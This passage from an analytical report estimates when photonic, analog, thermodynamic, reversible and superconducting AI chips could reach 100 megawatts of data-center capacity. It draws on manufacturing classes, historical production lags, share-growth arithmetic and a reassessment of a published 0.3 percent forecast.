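| Neurophos's first product | 235–470 | company projection | none | conversion; unclear for memory and cooling |

The highest figures belong to hardware that doesn't exist yet. The two peer-reviewed ones are also the lowest.

### How much new manufacturing do they need?

Neuromorphic chips, reversible chips, the thermodynamic chips of Extropic and Normal Computing, and EnCharge's capacitors all use standard manufacturing processes. Mythic's flash cells are also standard in that many chipmakers offer them, but only in processes several generations behind those used for the latest digital AI chips. Analog designs on a standard process must still handle variation between devices, because factories usually qualify their transistors only as digital switches.

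IBM's phase-change memory and TetraMem's resistive memory each add a material to the chip. The factory can put it between the layers of wiring above the transistors, so the transistors stay the same. TSMC already offers resistive memory for storing data, which gives TetraMem a head start. But TetraMem has to distinguish many levels in one cell, and that is harder than telling a 0 from a 1.

Different photonic processors fall into different classes. Lightmatter can use silicon photonics processes that factories developed for optical links. Lithium niobate is harder to use because lithium can contaminate a factory that makes transistors, so Q.ANT has its chips made on a dedicated pilot line in a converted part of an existing chip factory in Stuttgart. Neurophos says it needs only a standard process, but it has not yet shown a complete chip made that way.

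Only superconducting logic clearly needs a new production line. Its developers can use ordinary lithography and etching machines, but the junctions, wiring and memory need new processes, and the finished chip needs a refrigerator to operate.

| Family | First demonstration | Present milestone | Manufacturing class | Next date promised by a developer |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic | 1991 | research machines with thousands of chips; small products for sensors | standard process | none for Loihi |
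| Analog in-memory | 1989 | early products, no proven volume | standard process (Mythic, EnCharge) or added materials (IBM, TetraMem) | Mythic and Honda: prototypes in vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Thermodynamic | 1989 | test chips | standard process | Extropic: larger chip in 2026; Normal Computing: third chip around the end of 2027 |
| Reversible | early 1990s | test chip | standard process | Vaire: AI processor in 2027 |
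| Photonic | 2016 | working systems and customer pilots | silicon photonics process (Lightmatter) or added materials (Q.ANT) | Q.ANT: commercial systems in the second half of 2027; Neurophos: 2028 at the earliest |
| Superconducting | 1967 | working circuits | new production line | Snowcap: first basic chip by the end of 2026 |

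## When could unconventional AI chips reach data-center scale?

Developers of unconventional AI chips have promised test chips, prototypes and first commercial systems between 2026 and the early 2030s. None has promised 100 megawatts of installed hardware, but the historical cases allow a rough estimate of when that could happen:

year of data-center scale = year of first demonstration + laboratory-to-production lag + scale-up time

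Like the historical lags, the estimate applies only to a chip that eventually succeeds.

### A photonic chip, step by step

Photonic matrix multiplication suits this calculation because its first demonstration on a chip is recent. Shen, Harris and colleagues released their results in 2016 and published them in a journal in 2017. Starting from 2016 instead of 2017 would make every date below a year earlier.

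The best comparisons for the lag are technologies that used mostly existing factory equipment to make an unfamiliar structure. Strained silicon took about 12 years, high-bandwidth memory 15 and the FinFET 22. A reasonable upper limit is 25 years, the figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for EUV lithography. The first volume product would then appear between

2017 + 12 = 2029 and 2017 + 25 = 2042

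Google's TPU, CoWoS packaging and Cerebras's processors took roughly six to eight years to go from a first product to 100 megawatts. If the first unconventional AI chip products arrive between 2029 and 2042, adding six years to the early date and eight to the late one puts data-center scale between 2035 and 2050.

Even this wide range leaves out much of the historical record, since only four of the nine lags in the pooled table lie between 12 and 25 years. 3D NAND and copper wiring took nine years or less, which photonic chips can no longer beat because nine years have passed since 2017 without a volume product. The other seven technologies took longer, and three of them took 33 years or more. A photonic chip that took as long as those three would reach volume production between 2050 and 2057. The median of the seven is 22 years, which would put the first volume product in 2039 and, after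 seven years of scale-up, 100 megawatts in 2046.

The dates are earlier if the chip can use a standard process, or an existing silicon photonics process as Lightmatter's can. Better comparisons are then Google's first TPU, which took 15 months to develop, and silicon photonic transceivers, which took about six years. Lightmatter has not committed to such a chip, but a company that did so in 2026 could have a volume product between 2027 and 2032, two to ten years earlier than in the first calculation.

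### Estimates for each manufacturing class

For most other families, adding a lag of 12 to 25 years to the date of the first demonstration gives a range that has already passed. Intel presented its analog neural-network chip in 1989, which would put volume production between 2001 and 2014. Superconducting logic was first demonstrated in 1967, which would put volume production between 1979 and 1992. For decades, nobody had a strong reason to manufacture these families, much as with the hafnium gate.

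Development lags are more useful here. The estimates below assume that a capable company commits in 2026 and that the chip works.

Chips made with a standard process took from about one year (the TPU) to six years (silicon photonic transceivers) to develop. For technologies that added materials to the process, copper wiring gives a lower limit of three years, and the hafnium gate gives an upper limit of 12, which includes some research. EUV, the only case that required largely new equipment, took 22 years.

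Scale-up could take less time for a chip that already has customers waiting. Suppose its maker has installed 3 megawatts by the time volume production begins. Installed power then has to grow 33-fold, which takes about five years if it doubles each year, or a year and a half if it grows tenfold each year. The last column therefore gives a range of two to five years.

| Manufacturing class | Development lag (years) | First volume product | 100 megawatts after 6–8 more years | 100 megawatts if customers are waiting |
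|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard process | 1–6 | 2027–2032 | 2033–2040 | 2029–2037 |
| Standard process with added materials | 3–12 | 2029–2038 | 2035–2046 | 2031–2043 |
| New production line | 22 | 2048 | 2054–2056 | 2050–2053 |

Most of today's designs are unlikely to meet the early dates for the standard process. Google, Cerebras and Groq were building digital circuits, so they already knew the arithmetic would be exact. Developers of analog and thermodynamic chips still have to show that their chips run useful models accurately enough and that the complete system saves energy. Mythic, for example, still has no proven volume product 14 years after it was founded.

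The date for a new production line is the least reliable because it is based on a single case. Developers of superconducting chips can use existing lithography machines, so they may need much less than 22 years. But they also have to develop suitable memory, the lack of which contributed to the failure of IBM's earlier attempt, and nobody has a firm date for that.

### What 100 megawatts would mean

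A technology can reach data-center scale and still do very little of the world's AI work. Business Today (2026), citing a Stanford study, reports that AI data centers were using about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, including 11.8 gigawatts for the chips themselves. The rest went to cooling, networking and other equipment. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, similarly estimates a facility's total power by multiplying its chip power by 2.5. A technology using 100 megawatts would account for 0.34 percent of the 29.6 gigawatts. That share is smaller now because AI capacity has kept growing.

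It is also only about a tenth of the capacity of one very large site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a data center that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

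The threshold looks even smaller when compared with chip sales. Based on Epoch AI's figures for unit sales and chip power, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 would draw about 2.1 gigawatts, or 5.3 gigawatts including the rest of the facility. At the higher figure, the industry sold enough conventional hardware to fill a 100-megawatt facility about every two days.

These comparisons measure capacity by power, but a more efficient chip does more work per watt. If unconventional chips really used a tenth of the energy for the same work, 100 megawatts of them would match a gigawatt of ordinary hardware, roughly 3 percent of the capacity in late 2025.

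### How long a newcomer needs to gain a large share

The share of a new kind of hardware depends on how much faster it grows than everything else:

s(t) = s₀ × (g / G)ᵗ

Here s₀ is the starting share, t is the time in years, g is the factor by which the newcomer's computing capacity grows each year, and G is the same factor for all AI computing. Solving for the time gives

t = ln(s / s₀) / ln(g / G)

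Suppose a newcomer starts with 0.01 percent of total capacity and grows tenfold every year while the total triples. Its share then grows by a factor of 10/3 each year, so the thousandfold increase needed to reach 10 percent takes ln(1,000) / ln(10/3), or about 5.7 years.

Total capacity has been growing slightly faster than that, at 3.3-fold per year since 2022 according to Epoch AI (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). At 3.3-fold growth in total capacity, the newcomer needs 6.2 years. The estimate is based on chip sales through late 2025, so it does not show how many of the chips were already running.

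The newcomer's own growth matters even more.

| Yearly growth of the newcomer | Total doubles | Total grows 2.7-fold | Total grows 3.3-fold | Total grows 4.1-fold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tenfold | 4.3 years | 5.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Fivefold | 7.5 years | 11.2 years | 16.6 years | 34.8 years |
| Threefold | 17 years | 66 years | never | never |

Growing tenfold a year for six years would be extraordinary. Cerebras's revenue grew 3.7-fold in 2024, its best recent year, and OpenAI's power use roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI could grow that fast by renting chips that other companies already knew how to make in large numbers. A newcomer that tripled its capacity every year would slowly lose share if total capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

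However, total capacity can't keep growing that fast for long. In 6.2 years it would increase about 1,700-fold. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity Nvidia and Google sold grew about 2.8-fold per year between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, while the chips' total power draw grew about 2.25-fold per year. Performance per watt therefore improved by roughly 26 percent a year. If it kept improving at that rate, a 1,700-fold increase in capacity would leave AI data centers needing about 12,000 gigawatts, more than three times the world's average electricity generation today.

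Money sets an earlier limit on growth. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and speeding up production further would require dramatic economic changes. Total growth will probably slow before most unconventional chips reach volume production. The slowdown would help a newcomer gain share, as the first column of the table shows, unless it also scared off the newcomer's investors and customers.

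### The 0.3 percent forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made one of the few published forecasts about alternatives to today's chips. They estimated in 2023 that a superior alternative has about a 0.3 percent chance of serving AI by 2043:

20% × 5% × 30% = 0.3%

The factors can be read as the chance that a clearly better technology exists, the chance that manufacturers can produce it in time, and the chance that it becomes available for AI at sufficient scale. The forecast is part of a larger argument about "transformative AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Transformative AGI would take far more than 100 megawatts of hardware, so the odds of reaching that smaller scale are different.

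Much expert opinion supports a low first factor. When IEEE Spectrum asked specialists in 2022 about computing in 2047, Sayeef Salahuddin of Berkeley expected transistors to remain the most important computing element. Suman Datta of Georgia Tech thought that even their basic principle, an electric field acting on a channel, would probably stay the same. Measurements are consistent with these views, since none has shown a clear energy advantage for any of today's alternatives in a complete system running a large AI model.

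But an AI chip doesn't have to replace the transistor everywhere. Sri Samavedam of imec limited his prediction to most general-purpose computing, and Gabriel Loh of AMD pointed out that manufacturers can put silicon chips and chips made of newer materials in one package. A photonic or analog part could then do one step of the work and leave the rest to ordinary transistors. There are also many candidates. If ten independent technologies each had a 5 percent chance of being clearly better at some important AI task, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The candidates aren't fully independent, because they all compete with the same improving digital chips, but 20 percent still looks somewhat low for such a limited role.

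The second factor, 5 percent, is the hardest to defend if the technology already works in a laboratory. Photonic computing would have 26 years, from 2017 to 2043, to reach volume production. Of the seven historical technologies that took longer than nine years, four (57 percent) did so within 26 years. But all seven eventually reached volume production, and most laboratory devices probably never do. The 5 percent figure would be right if about one in 11 devices like photonic chips ever reached volume production, because 57 percent divided by 11 is about 5 percent.

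A one-in-11 chance is plausible for an average laboratory device, but it seems too pessimistic for one already known to be clearly better. The second factor should assume the device is clearly better, because multiplying probabilities works only if each one takes the earlier steps as given. A chip that cut the energy AI uses by a large factor would attract money, engineers and customers, which would raise its chance of being manufactured and used.

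The third factor depends on what counts as serving AI. If the first volume product appears in 2039, the median date for photonic chips, the newcomer has four years to grow by 2043. Even if each year it grew tenfold and the total grew 3.3-fold, its share could rise from 0.01 percent to only about 0.8 percent. The 30 percent figure may therefore be high if serving AI means having enough hardware to do most of the world's work. It seems low if 100 megawatts is enough, because four years is within the two-to-five-year range for a product with waiting customers.

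Multiplying estimates of 40, 20 and 60 percent for the three factors gives a 4.8 percent chance of reaching 100 megawatts by 2043. These estimates are judgments, and a reader who thinks energy savings are close could easily choose higher ones. The outcome would still be unlikely, but its probability is 16 times the original forecast, mostly because the target is much smaller.

The deadline also has a large effect on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. They gave transformative AGI a 0.4 percent chance by 2043 and 41 percent by 2100. In a later online discussion, Sanders guessed, "without much thought", that the chance by 2053 might be 3 percent. He considered ten extra years a huge advantage, partly because they leave more time to build factories. Extra time matters for new hardware too, since several of the ranges above extend into the 2040s and a few years' delay can make a chip miss the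 deadline.

### Reasons to expect shorter lags

AI companies have more reason to finance new chip technologies than anyone had to finance the earlier ones. Scott Thompson estimated that developing Intel's tri-gate transistor cost up to $2 billion or more. At $1 trillion a year, AI companies spend that much in about 18 hours. A small part of this money could pay for several competing development programs, dedicated pilot lines and guaranteed orders for suppliers.

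Most of the money, however, goes to chips and buildings that companies want to use soon. The large cloud companies are also running out of cash for long-term projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need loans or savings to spend more, and a program that takes ten years to pay off is easy to cut.

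High spending also improves the conventional chips that new ones must compete with. Adner and Kapoor found that new lithography machines replaced old ones more slowly when the old ones kept improving. Google's 2025 Ironwood chip has about 2.75 times the peak 8-bit performance per watt of its 2023 TPU v5e, based on Epoch AI's figures. A startup that set out in 2023 to triple the TPU's efficiency would have had little advantage left by 2025.

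Narrow workloads make development easier. Google could put its first TPU into service quickly because six programs made up nearly all the work, and a photonic chip may likewise need to do only one operation well. But the remaining operations limit the gain. If matrix multiplication uses 60 percent of a system's energy and a new chip cuts that to zero, the system still uses the other 40 percent, so its efficiency improves 2.5-fold at most. AI models can also change during a long development program, as they did for Groq.

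Of the reasons for optimism, the ability to use existing factories has the best support in the historical record. It accounts for most of the difference between the TPU's 15 months and EUV's 22 years, and it removes most of the difficulty of scaling up. At one kilowatt per processor and 29 good chips per wafer, 100 megawatts of processors would require about 3,400 wafers. Photonic processors could need many more because their optical parts are so large, but a company with a working process could order the wafers from an existing factory.

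AI-assisted research can speed up engineers' computer work, such as designing circuits, checking them, simulating devices and choosing the next experiment. It can do much less to shorten the time wafers spend in the factory or chips spend in reliability tests. Wang gives three hypothetical scenarios for digital chips up to 2031, in which the time from specification to a qualified chip falls by 14, 32 or 50 percent. In the middle scenario, specification and circuit design become four times as fast and verification twice as fast, but fabrication and assembly speed up by only 3 percent. Chipmakers and their suppliers have reported computing masks 40 to 60 times faster, but this does not make lithography machines expose wafers faster. The largest saving may come from catching mistakes before fabrication, since each one avoided can save a full pass through the factory. Wang's scenarios would shorten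 a four-year program by about seven months to two years, though the savings would probably be smaller for a new material, which needs more physical experiments. AI systems that could run a laboratory and choose most experiments themselves might shorten that work too, but not the time it takes to fabricate the wafers.

Together, these arguments make the early half of the range more likely for chips that use a standard process. They apply less to chips that need added materials, and least to chips that need a new production line, because the equipment has to work before anyone can learn from using it. Even if EUV's 22 years were shortened by a third, about 15 would remain, so a program that began in 2026 on that schedule would reach volume production around 2041.

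### How promised dates compare

Most of the developers' dates look early beside the historical ranges, but many of them are for earlier milestones.

| Developer | What it has promised | Promised date | Estimated first volume product for its class |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Snowcap | First basic superconducting chip | end of 2026 | 2048 |
| Q.ANT | Commercial photonic systems | second half of 2027 | 2029–2038 |
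| Vaire | Reversible AI processor | 2027 | 2027–2032 |
| Neurophos | First photonic chips, in thousands | 2028 at the earliest | 2027–2032 |
| Mythic, with Honda | Analog prototypes in test vehicles | late 2020s or early 2030s | 2027–2032 |

Snowcap's first basic chip is only a test chip, so the company could meet its date and still be decades from volume production. Q.ANT's systems could go on sale in 2027 but not sell in large numbers, as happened with Cerebras's in 2020. Vaire's promise is more ambitious, since its published tests cover only small circuits and 2027 is the earliest year in the range.

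Neurophos has given the clearest date for shipments. Five thousand of its chips at 1.5 kilowatts each would draw 7.5 megawatts, so even a successful launch in 2028 would leave the company far below data-center scale. If installed power then doubled every year, it would pass 100 megawatts in about 2032. If the chips' modulators need special materials or steps, the range of 2029 to 2038 applies better.

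Past schedules give some idea of how far these dates could slip. The industry's roadmaps were accurate for the FinFET once Intel had committed to it, but they were ten years too early for EUV, whose light source was still far too weak. Neurophos and Q.ANT are closer to the EUV case until they publish measurements of a complete chip with the promised performance.

### How much warning governments would have

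Governments that regulate AI hardware mostly watch advanced digital processors, the factories that make them and the memory they use. An analog chip made at 28 or 40 nm could do without all three. It might also be missing from public data, because Epoch AI's sales figures cover only the five largest makers of AI chips, not smaller ones such as Groq and Cerebras. The omission hardly affects the total today, but a new kind of hardware would probably start with a company of that size.

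The estimates suggest that a chip made with a standard process could reach 100 megawatts in three to 14 years, counting from 2026. The three-year figure requires a volume product in 2027, which no current developer seems close to having. A first volume product, together with an independent test on a large AI model, would be a more useful signal. Regulators would then have two to eight years before the hardware reached 100 megawatts. That is long enough to add it to their reporting rules if they measured the work a chip can do as well as the power it draws.
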